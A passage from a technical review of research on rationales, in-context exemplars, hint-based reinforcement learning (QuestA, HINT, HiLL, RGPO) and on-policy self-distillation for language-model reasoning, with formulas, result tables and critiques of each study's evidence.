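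Changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97 across the datasets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, since rationales improve both on harder tasks. Some of the correlation may come from how calibration error is calculated. If a model gives the same answer in nearly all ten samples, its confidence is close to 1 and its calibration error is close to its error rate, so any gain in accuracy also counts as a gain in calibration.

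In a repeat of the comparison using prompting alone, GPT-3.5 answered with and without a rationale. Rationales again helped on some tasks but not others, and calibration tended to improve. The link between a task's difficulty and the gain from rationales was less clear than it had been in training.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

The studies so far compare either different ways of training, or writing a rationale with not writing one. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, directly compared training with prompting. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of statements or put the whole set in its prompt (a large sample, for the biggest sets). The statements are facts, not rationales, but the test questions require the model to reason from them.

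One test used descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In training, her name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. With the training set in its prompt, the model was almost always right. The fine-tuned model was almost never right, although guessing would be right 25% of the time. It always chose the name of some other celebrity whose name had come after the description in training.

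The gap was smaller in other tests. For made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting still did better than fine-tuning on the reversed question. Nonsense words seem to make a long prompt harder to use, because accuracy on the celebrity test also fell substantially when the researchers replaced the names with invented words. In a set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. A smaller version of Gemini did better on some questions after fine-tuning on the facts than with the facts in its prompt.

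Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting, which had worked better, to improve fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they had a model read the statements and write out what followed from them. In one prompt, they asked it to restate a single sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second, they gave it the whole training set followed by one document and asked for every consequence of combining them. A model fine-tuned on the original statements and these inferences was nearly as accurate as the prompted model on the celebrity test, and often did better than the prompted model on the larger set.

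This method is close to context distillation, and it needs much more computation than plain fine-tuning, both to write the inferences and to train on them. The experiments give each model the same facts but do not equalize the computation.

Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences improved the results further. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that when a document states a fact in several ways, the first version makes the later ones easy to predict, so the model learns less from them. Tan and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in much the same way.

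A smaller experiment in the paper tested the order of reason and answer. The model was fine-tuned on eight examples of an invented procedure for transforming formulas, loosely similar to taking a derivative. Fine-tuning worked better when each training answer began with a remark identifying the type of formula, such as an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. Neither putting the remark after the answer nor adding random statements about mathematics produced this improvement. The benefit may therefore come mostly from writing the remark at test time. However, a remark beginning "This looks like" is less natural after the answer, so the order may also have mattered during training.

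### Exemplars for models that already reason

The exemplars of 2022 helped mainly by getting a model to write out its reasoning, so they add little to a model that does this without them. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested newer open models, including Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

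On GSM8K, the models did best without exemplars once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring program. Exemplars had seemed to help because the original program took the last number in the response as the answer and missed many boxed answers. Models given exemplars copied their format and ended with "So the answer is", followed by the number.

Several established methods of choosing exemplars for each question rarely did better than the instruction alone. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points. Exemplars written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, improved on the traditional ones but did not reliably beat having none. Exemplars clearly helped the small LLaMA-3.2-1B and two older models with 7 billion parameters. These gains remained with the corrected scoring, so they reflect better reasoning and not just a better format.

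Much of the exemplars' content seems to have little effect on the newer models. Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the exemplars with "XXX", and in most settings accuracy hardly changed. The older model that Wang, Min and colleagues tested was far more sensitive to irrelevant rationales.

Exemplars can reduce the accuracy of models trained specifically to reason at length. *From Harm to Help* (2025) put long worked solutions before questions from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests, and fell further as the number of exemplars increased. Two of the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the exemplars were written in the same style, so unfamiliar writing can't explain their decline. AIME has so few questions that any single drop is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all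 ten comparisons.

Exemplars can do harm even when they contain no mistakes. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) altered the inputs of exemplars for sentiment classification, logical reasoning and mathematical word problems, while keeping their answers correct. Accuracy sometimes fell substantially, especially in smaller models, on harder tasks, and when more of the exemplars were altered. The paper's explanation is that the altered exemplars no longer resemble the question, and so mislead the model about the kind of problem it has to solve.

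In these tests, general demonstrations of how to reason helped capable models little and may have distracted them. The models were mostly open and well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which probably need such demonstrations even less. The exemplars showed how to solve familiar kinds of problems, so the results are little evidence about rationales that contain information the model lacks.

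### Rationales from another model

A second model can supply a rationale about the question at hand, which no fixed set of exemplars can do. *RATIONALYST* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of LLaMA-3-8B fine-tuned to state the reasoning that ordinary text leaves out. The researchers trained it on about 79,000 short rationales, most from web text and the rest from the training sets of GSM8K and ECQA, a commonsense dataset. A copy of the model without this fine-tuning wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that made the text that followed sufficiently more probable, a criterion similar to the one *Quiet-STaR* uses to reward thoughts.

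An ordinary LLaMA-3-8B solves the problem one step at a time. At each step, RATIONALYST writes a rationale r for what should come next, such as "Now we should calculate the sum". Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of using r. In the first, the solver proposes several next steps without r in its prompt, and the program picks the step s with the highest p(s | T, r), where T is the question and the solution so far. In the second, they added r to the solver's prompt before it proposed any steps. For this comparison, they trained RATIONALYST only on rationales from the dataset in question.

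| Use of the rationale | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 72.6 |
| To choose among the solver's steps | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| In the solver's prompt | 77.5 | 72.2 |

The same rationales helped when used to choose among reasoning steps but had no effect when placed in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues explain that a flawed rationale in the prompt can lead the solver into a wrong step, while a flawed rationale used for scoring can only affect the choice among steps the solver generated itself. With the web rationales added, choosing steps this way raised the average score on seven tests by just under four points. The extra computation at inference is unlikely to be the main cause, because using an untrained LLaMA-3-8B to judge the steps gave no gain.

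Rationales in the prompt did help in *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Its method, RationaleTS, predicts how a quantity will change from a chart of recent measurements. GPT-5 first receives past charts with their outcomes and writes rationales that connect features of each chart to what happened next. This is rationalization in the sense of STaR, but the rationales are kept for retrieval instead of training. For a new chart, the program retrieves the five rationales whose charts and descriptions match best and adds them to the prompt of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which makes the prediction.

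The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms. The tasks are to predict whether the S&P 500 share index will move by more than 1% the next day, whether a wind turbine's output will rise, and how busy a road will be.

| What GPT-4o-mini received with the chart | Shares | Wind power | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 45.2 | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| A prompt to reason step by step | 51.6 | 67.0 | 42.1 |
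| Ordinary exemplars | 62.5 | 65.5 | 44.1 |
| Retrieved rationales | 69.8 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| Retrieved rationales with their outcomes | 64.9 | 68.0 | not tested |
| Randomly chosen rationales | 57.1 | 63.5 | not tested |

These tasks suit the method for the reasons Hase and Bansal gave. A model is unlikely to know in advance how weather affects traffic on one road, and a rationale about one day can apply to a similar day. Relevance mattered, since random rationales did much worse than retrieved ones. Adding the past outcomes also lowered the scores, possibly because the model copied an outcome instead of reasoning about the new chart. Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar shortcut when they left the correct choice marked.

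GPT-5 wrote the rationales, but its greater ability does not seem to fully explain GPT-4o-mini's results. Given only the charts, GPT-5 scored 66.5, 69.5 and 61.4, below GPT-4o-mini with the rationales on all three tasks. GPT-5 had the record of past outcomes when it wrote the rationales, but not when it worked from the charts alone. The lead is small, however. Liu and colleagues tested on a fifth of their five years of share data, or about 250 trading days, so three points is a difference of roughly eight days.

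## Partial solutions as hints in reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

In STaR, a model that failed a question tried again with the correct answer in its prompt, a method Zelikman and colleagues called rationalization. Since 2025, researchers have applied this idea to reinforcement learning. The hint is now usually part of a worked solution, or advice based on one.

### Why a question that always fails gives no update

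Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of G responses to a question x, and the verifier gives each response oᵢ a reward Rᵢ of 1 or 0. The advantage of a response is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving out some refinements, the update changes the weights in the direction

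Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | x),

where π(oᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes oᵢ in response to x. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less so. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the weights don't change.

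When a single response succeeds with probability p, a group contains both right and wrong responses with probability

s(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

A group of eight responses is useful if it contains both correct and incorrect ones. The chance of this is about 99% when the success rate p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.01. A hint that raises p from 0.01 to 0.2 raises the chance of a useful group to 83%.

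### Half a solution in the prompt

For QuestA, Li and colleagues took 220,000 mathematics problems and kept the 26,000 that a small model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then added the first half of the written solution to each prompt. One problem gives an equation for a function f on the positive integers and asks for the possible values of f(1000). Its hint contains the solution's main findings: f(f(n)) = n for every n, f leaves odd numbers unchanged, and f either leaves each even number unchanged or swaps it with another even number. The model still has to use these findings to determine the possible values of f(1000).

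They trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already specialized in mathematics, for 100 steps with half of each solution as a hint and then for 1,900 steps with a quarter. At each stage, they dropped the problems that the model solved more than half the time with the hint. The table gives average accuracy without hints on five sets of competition problems.

| Training | Steps | Average accuracy (%) |
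|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.14 |
| Same problems without hints | 2,000 | 60.44 |
| Half of each solution throughout | 2,000 | 60.26 |
| Half, then a quarter | 1,100 | 61.05 |
| Half, then a quarter | 2,000 | 63.26 |

Training on hard problems without hints raised the model's accuracy by 7.3 points, which was most of the improvement. Adding hints raised it another 2.8 points and nearly halved the number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy. However, revealing half of every solution throughout training was no better than revealing nothing.

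The quarter-length hints made the problems only slightly easier. Before training, Nemotron-1.5B failed all eight attempts at 3,812 problems when given no hint, 3,155 when given a quarter of the solution, and 143 when given half. The successful run therefore spent 95% of its steps on prompts almost as hard as those in the test. A third stage without hints brought no further gain.

Training with hints also improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on single attempts while lowering pass@k for large k, because the model increasingly repeats solutions it was already likely to produce. QuestA achieved higher pass@k than training without hints at every k tested. With 32 attempts at each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the original model failed every attempt on 11 problems, compared with 5 for the QuestA model.

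Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the faster learning. Suppose a model writes the first half of a solution correctly once in 100 attempts and, given a correct first half, finishes it once in 100. It then needs about 10,000 attempts to solve the problem alone, but only about 100 with the first half in its prompt. This explains how a hint helps the model find a solution, but explains less about what the model learns, because their proof updates a simplified model on the question without the hint, whereas their experiments keep the hint in the prompt used to compute the loss.

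### An insight in place of part of the answer

Wang and colleagues argue that partial solutions encourage a model to complete someone else's line of reasoning. Their method, HINT, instead supplies one sentence with the key insight. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models being trained, writes the sentence from the question and its final answer. The sentence must not reveal the answer or the numbers used to calculate it. The model being trained first tries the question unaided and gets the sentence only if every attempt fails.

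HINT leaves the sentence out of the loss prompt, so the responses may fit the question alone poorly. The method limits the damage by comparing each token's probability under the model being updated with its probability under the model that generated it. From the logarithms of these ratios, it calculates

affinity = (share of tokens within a set limit) × exp(−spread / τ).

The share gives more weight to tokens with large advantages. The spread is the standard deviation of the log ratios within the limit, and τ is half the limit. Groups with lower affinity get smaller updates.

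On four mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 29.0% after GRPO, 32.2% with the insights added, and 33.8% with the affinity weighting as well. BREAD, a method that reveals just enough of a solution for some attempts to succeed, reached 30.4%. Its solutions came from the same 72-billion-parameter model as HINT's insights, so a larger helper model doesn't explain HINT's lead. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lead was largest on the hardest MATH-500 problems, where HINT scored 66.4% and both GRPO and BREAD scored 58.2%.

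Wang and colleagues' published example is less convincing than these scores. The task is to find a + b, given that exactly 2009 positive integers, including 1776, can't be written as ma + nb with m and n zero or more. The hint is a question about how many positive integers can't be written this way, but the model had already used the correct formula for that number in its failed attempt. It failed because it chose a = 42 and b = 99, which share a factor of 3, without checking the other possibilities. In the hinted attempt, it checked them and found 50 and 83. It might have done the same in a second attempt without the hint.

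### Choosing hints that the model relies on less

QuestA, the method of Liao and colleagues, and HiLL (Xia and colleagues) all keep the hint in the prompt when computing the loss. Any transfer to questions without hints must therefore come through the shared weights, and inoculation prompting shows that a prompt kept throughout training can prevent a behaviour from becoming the default. HiLL tries to reduce this risk by choosing hints that the model depends on less.

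HiLL trains two models together, a "reasoner" that solves problems and a "hinter" that writes hints.

1. The reasoner writes eight responses to a question. If any are correct, training continues with ordinary GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the hinter reads the question, one failed response and a reference solution, and writes four hints.
3. The reasoner writes eight responses with each valid hint in its prompt.
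4. Each hint receives a score, and the responses to the best one replace the failed responses.
5. The reasoner's GRPO update uses the question with that hint. The hinter has its own GRPO update, in which the four hints are the group and their scores are the rewards.

The score of a hint h is

s(p_h) × exp(−max(ρ̂, 0) / 0.3),

where p_h is the success rate with the hint and ρ̂ is an estimate of hint reliance. The first factor favours hints that produce a mixture of right and wrong responses. The second lowers the score when correct responses depend heavily on the hint.

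Xia and colleagues define the hint reliance of a response o as

ρ(o) = log π(o | x, h) − log π(o | x),

and average it over the correct responses written with the hint to get ρ. If the hint doubles the probability of a response, its reliance is log 2, or about 0.7. If the hint makes the response ten times as probable, its reliance is about 2.3.

This average limits how low the success rate without the hint can be. Call that rate p. The probability of a correct response is the chance of being correct times the chance of writing that particular response among all the correct ones:

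π(o | x, h) = p_h π(o | x, h, correct) and π(o | x) = p π(o | x, correct).

Substituting these into the definition gives

ρ(o) = log(p_h / p) + log [π(o | x, h, correct) / π(o | x, correct)].

Averaged over correct hinted responses, the last term becomes a KL divergence, which is never negative. Therefore ρ ≥ log(p_h / p), and

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ).

If a model succeeds half the time with the hint, a reliance of 0.7 guarantees a success rate of at least about 0.25 without it, while a reliance of 2.3 guarantees only about 0.05.

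The bound describes the model as it is when it writes the responses, before it has learned from them. HiLL uses a hint only when all eight unaided attempts fail, and if the bound guarantees an unaided success rate of 0.25, the chance of that was at most 10%. A hint that makes a very hard question manageable can't have low reliance in this sense. For example, if p = 0.001 and p_h = 0.5, reliance must be at least 6.2.

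In practice, HiLL divides each response's reliance by its number of tokens before averaging, because long responses would otherwise tend to receive larger values. The bound does not strictly apply to this estimate, and the difference can be large. For example, if a hint gives away the answer, it might raise the probability of one answer token from 0.01 to 0.99 and change nothing else in a 500-token response. The total reliance is then 4.6, so the bound guarantees only that the unhinted success rate is at least about one hundredth of the hinted one. The length-normalized estimate is 0.009, and the hint keeps 97% of its score.

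One of the hints that Xia and colleagues present as conceptual seems to leak the answer. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint mentions "a result just above 25". HiLL is supposed to reject hints that leak the answer, but it didn't reject this one.

The penalty still improved the results. The table gives the average on six mathematics tests without hints.

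| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Self-written hints (Liao and colleagues) | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The penalty also made the hints shorter. For one geometry problem, the hinter trained with the penalty wrote 18 words suggesting that the reasoner introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, while the hinter trained without it wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and equations. Xia and colleagues also found that introducing a hint with "Here is a hint to help you" increased the reasoner's reliance on hints, because it began responses with phrases such as "Given the hint", which make no sense when there is no hint.

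HiLL took 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO with the Llama model and 2.6 times as long with the Qwen model. Both methods ran for 500 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO would catch up with the same amount of computation.

### Removing the hint before the update

In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO), Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) use a hint to find a correct response, then train the model to give that response to the question alone. They argue that keeping the hint in the prompt when computing the loss would teach the model to rely on rationales at inference.

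RGPO divides each reference solution into N segments and goes through the training set N + 1 times, with no hints in the first pass. For each question, it does the following.

1. The model writes K responses to the question alone, and GRPO or a similar algorithm uses them for an ordinary update.
2. If the question currently has a hint, the model also writes K responses to a longer prompt. This contains the question, the revealed segments, an earlier response and its score, with an instruction to write a new solution that doesn't mention any of these.
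3. RGPO accepts a guided response only if it scores higher than every unguided one.
4. Supervised fine-tuning makes the accepted responses more probable after the question alone. A small weight λ sets how much this counts beside the ordinary update.
5. If every unguided response failed, the next pass reveals one more segment. If any succeeded, it reveals one fewer.

With four unguided responses, the hint tends to shrink once the success rate passes about 16%. In one run, about 20% of the questions had hints in the second pass and 15% in the third. *ADHint* (2025) also bases the hint's length on how well the model does without one, but puts the hint at the start of the response for the model to continue.

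In one RGPO example, the task is to count the ways to use 12 units of colonists on five Earth-like planets, which need two units each, and six Mars-like planets, which need one each. The model's first response included a case with eight Mars-like planets and gave a total of 110. The revealed segment was only a vague suggestion about combinations and constraints, cut off mid-word. Given this segment and told that its answer was wrong, the model applied the limit of six and got the correct total of 100.

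The benefit of guided attempts is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that an unguided attempt succeeds, and s the chance that a guided attempt does after the unguided ones have failed. With K unguided and K_g guided attempts, the chance of finding at least one correct solution is

1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^(K_g).

For p = 0.01, s = 0.2 and eight attempts of each kind, this is 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.8⁸, or about 85%. Sixteen unguided attempts would find a solution only about 15% of the time.

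Phan, Hegde and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions with 16 options each, so a random attempt had a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all four right. Eight kinds of difficult decision recurred across problems, and the reference solutions were always wrong about three of them. The full solution also revealed the final answer.

| Training method | Hard test problems solved without hints (%) |
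|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0 |
| GRPO with the full solution always in the prompt | 1.0 |
| GRPO with an added update that keeps the hint | 0.4 |
| GRPO with fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 12.8 |
| RGPO without the check on guided responses | 12.8 |
| RGPO with the full solution for every problem | 1.0 |
| RGPO | 99.5 |

RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. These made the model more likely to make the difficult decisions on other problems, where ordinary GRPO could then make progress. Without the check on guided responses, the model also learned the mistakes in the reference solutions.

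The gap between 0.4% and 99.5% is weaker evidence about the loss prompt than it appears. RGPO removed the hint but also replaced a GRPO update with supervised training. The run that kept the hint was still improving on individual decisions when training stopped after 48 updates. The simulation also fixed in advance how often a hint would determine a step, which a real language model has to learn.

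Like STaR's filter, RGPO's check on the final answer can accept poor reasoning that reaches the right answer. In one published example, the task was to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. The response correctly gave 36, but relied partly on an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers, much of it carried over from the failed attempt. That attempt had also reached 36 and lost its reward only because of its format. RGPO would accept the new response and train the model on its reasoning.

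*Beacon* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, computes its loss with the hint removed from the current model's prompt but kept in the prompt for the older copy that generated the responses. The ratio between the two models' probabilities then accounts for the change of prompt, as importance sampling does in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*.

### Finding a solution and learning it

The discovery formula gives the chance that a correct solution appears, not the chance that the model can produce it unaided later. Phan, Hegde and colleagues derive a condition for the second step. Let L be the average of −log π(o | x) over the accepted responses. By the same factorization as in HiLL's bound,

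L = −log p + D + constant,

where D is the KL divergence of the accepted responses from the correct responses the model would write to the question alone. Training lowers L, but this can happen in two ways. The success rate p can rise, or D can shrink as the model's correct responses come to resemble the accepted ones in style or method. An increase in p is guaranteed only if L falls by more than the initial value of D. When the accepted responses are simply the correct hinted ones, D is the same divergence that Xia and colleagues dropped to obtain their bound.

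A higher score with hints does not guarantee a higher score without them. On mathematics problems with images, a model trained with the full solution always in its prompt scored 95.2% when the test prompt included a correct solution, while the RGPO model scored 93.8%. Without solutions, the model trained on full solutions scored 33.6% and the RGPO model scored 38.4%. Scrambled solutions lowered these scores to 20.4% and 25.5%, so both models still gave some weight to misleading text.

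In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) retrained two Qwen3 base models with QuestA. When they removed the hints from the training problems, pass@8 fell by 27.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. They interpret this as heavy reliance on the hint. Half a solution would help any model, so some of the drop is unavoidable, and a model trained without hints would be a useful control.

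On new problems without hints, QuestA averaged slightly below plain GRPO on four sets of competition problems with both models, but scored above it on GPQA Diamond. Le and colleagues describe QuestA as revealing half of each solution and don't mention the later stage, which reveals a quarter. Li and colleagues had also found no benefit from half-solutions alone, so the lower competition scores may not contradict the original result.

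The next table compares average mathematics scores without hints at test time. The studies used different tests, and Le and colleagues report pass@8, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Tested by | Hint in the loss prompt | Model | GRPO without hints | Hinted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestA | Li and colleagues | Kept | Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| QuestA | Le and colleagues | Kept | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.7 | 34.8 |
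| HiLL | Xia and colleagues | Kept | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| HiLL | Le and colleagues | Kept | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| HINT | Wang and colleagues | Removed | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 | 42.9 |
| RGPO | Phan, Hegde and colleagues | Removed | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.7 | 26.8 |

Hinted training usually transfers, with gains of two or three points in most of these comparisons, and it can do so whether or not the hint stays in the loss prompt. RGPO's larger gain calls for some caution. Phan, Hegde and colleagues give HINT a score of 21.8 with Qwen2.5-3B, but Wang and colleagues report 33.8 for the same model and tests. Wang and colleagues also report 29.0 for plain GRPO, which is higher than RGPO's 26.8. The two papers list identical scores for the untrained model, so the difference must come from training. RGPO's lead over the other methods in its own table may reflect how well those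 methods were run as much as it reflects the loss prompt.

A hint may not need to contain a solution. Phan, Hegde and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. It solved 40.0% of the test puzzles with hints from a solver program and 36.7% with hints that described only its error, for example that its result was 12 too small. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of one thirtieth, so the difference could be a single puzzle.

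Le and colleagues try to keep the effect of the hint at test time without providing the hint. Their method, ASH, trains the model with GRPO on both hinted and plain questions. It also learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations at every token. Training adjusts the vector to make responses written with the hint more probable after the plain question, relative to responses written without it. ASH uses the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain a particular solution.

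On four sets of competition problems, pass@8 with the vector was 39.5% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 55.8% for the larger, compared with 35.7% and 50.5% after GRPO. Without the vector, the same trained models scored 35.7% and 51.3%. Nearly all of the gain over GRPO therefore depended on adding the vector at test time, and training on hinted questions did little to improve the models' unaided performance.

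## A model that teaches itself while reading the solution, 2026

In hinted reinforcement learning, every token of a correct response gets the same advantage, so training makes unnecessary steps more probable along with the step that solved the problem. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in January 2026, instead uses the solution to judge each token of an attempt.

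### One step of on-policy self-distillation

The paper's example problem is to find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The reference solution is f′(x) = 6x + 2, so f′(2) = 14. Training on this problem takes four steps.

1. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The trainer puts the same attempt after a longer prompt, which contains the problem, the reference solution, and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem independently. The model with this prompt is the teacher.
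3. At each position in the attempt, the student and the teacher both assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher keeps the model's original weights throughout.

Let s be the reference solution, o the attempt, and o₍<n₎ the part of the attempt before token n. The loss for one problem is

L(θ) = (1/|o|) Σ D( p_T(· | x, s, o₍<n₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, o₍<n₎) ),

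where D is the KL divergence, p_T and p_θ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sum runs over the positions in the attempt.

Suppose that after "f′(x) = 6x" the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.6 and the minus sign 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence at this position is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4), or about 0.33. The update raises the student's score for the plus sign in proportion to the difference between 0.95 and 0.6, which is 0.35.

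The order of the two distributions in D matters. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps with the teacher first, as in the formula, but only to 37.5% with the student first.

Zhao and colleagues also had to limit the influence of style words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore". In Qwen3-1.7B, the average divergence was 0.85 on these words and 0.14 on mathematical terms, such as "factor" and "equation", so without a limit the model would mostly have learned a manner of writing. They capped how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss at a position, a technique called clipping, which prevented a collapse in accuracy. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, give the cap as 0.05. A cap that low also cuts large corrections to the mathematics, such as the term of 0.44 for the plus sign in the derivative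 example.

### Credit for each token

STaR credits a response as a whole or not at all. A simpler version of OPSD, which considers only the tokens the student actually wrote, shows the difference. It gives token n the reward

r_n = log p_T(o_n | x, s, o₍<n₎) − log p_θ(o_n | x, o₍<n₎).

If the student writes the minus sign in the example, that token's reward is ln(0.05/0.4), or about −2.1, while the correct "6x" before it might get a reward near zero. OPSD never checks the final answer, so it can learn from a question on which every attempt fails, where STaR without a hint and GRPO learn nothing. Comparing the whole vocabulary worked somewhat better than scoring only the written tokens, with pass@8 on AIME 2025 of 84.1% versus 82.1% for Qwen3-4B.

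At the start of training, when both copies have the same weights, the rewards for an attempt add up to log p(o | x, s) − log p(o | x). This is Xia and colleagues' formula for hint reliance, which HiLL is designed to keep low. OPSD instead trains the model to give higher probability, without the solution, to the tokens that seeing the solution makes more likely. This helps if the solution makes them more likely because they are good steps, but it could do harm if they are only what someone who already knows the answer would write.

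### Results against GRPO

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. In thinking mode, these models write a long, exploratory chain of thought before answering. During training, this mode was off for the student and on for the teacher, because this combination produced the largest divergence on mathematical terms. The mode was on during testing. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

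| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD needed much less computation, because it used one short attempt per problem while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The gains in accuracy are less certain. The "best" columns take the highest score on each test during training, which inflates both methods' scores. At a fixed 100 steps, OPSD scored below GRPO's best on the two larger models. Its clear lead on the smallest model is also uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper, with different sampling settings and a fourth test, reported 30.4% for OPSD and 30.5% for GRPO. The problems also suited GRPO badly, because most groups of attempts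 received identical rewards. Training OPSD for more than 100 steps could make its performance collapse.

### Learning from the model's own successes

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in the same month. It needs no reference solution. When one of the model's attempts at a question succeeds, SDPO puts that attempt in the teacher's prompt and uses it to score the others. For coding problems, the prompt can also include feedback such as an error message. Another difference is that the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

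SDPO did especially well on undergraduate-level chemistry questions. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B had improved from 41.2% to 80.9% with SDPO, compared with 74.5% with GRPO. Olmo3-7B-Instruct, an open model from another family, improved from 22.8% to 80.0%, compared with 57.5% for the better of two versions of GRPO.

SDPO's responses were also up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's. One question was about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait" and the remark "Wait I'm going in circles", and chose the wrong answer. The model trained with SDPO chose the right answer in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues concluded that words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" were often filler.

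### What a model writes with the solution in view

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with SDPO on a large set of mathematics problems. Responses became shorter, as in chemistry, but accuracy fell instead of rising.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues first looked at how a solution in the prompt changes what a model writes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's responses, and chose 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The solutions were earlier correct responses, each with a long exploratory part and a short final write-up. They counted uses of ten words that tend to express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

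| Added to the prompt | Share correct | Tokens written | Uncertainty words | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up only | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the complete solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Complete solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The high score with the complete solution is expected, since the solution contains the answer. The change in style is more informative. Responses were about one-seventh as long, and uncertainty words appeared a third as often per token. The final write-up alone raised the score a good deal but had little effect on style. The model seems to stop exploring mainly when its prompt already contains the exploration.

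One problem is to count the ways to place eight rooks on squares of one colour on a 9 × 9 board so that none attacks another. Without the solution in its prompt, the model wrote out several methods and doubts about them before it split the white squares into two separate groups. After reaching the correct total of 40,320, it wrote that this equals 8! and included a question about why. With the solution in its prompt, it split the squares into the two groups with few digressions and reached the same total.

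### Fine-tuning on correct answers

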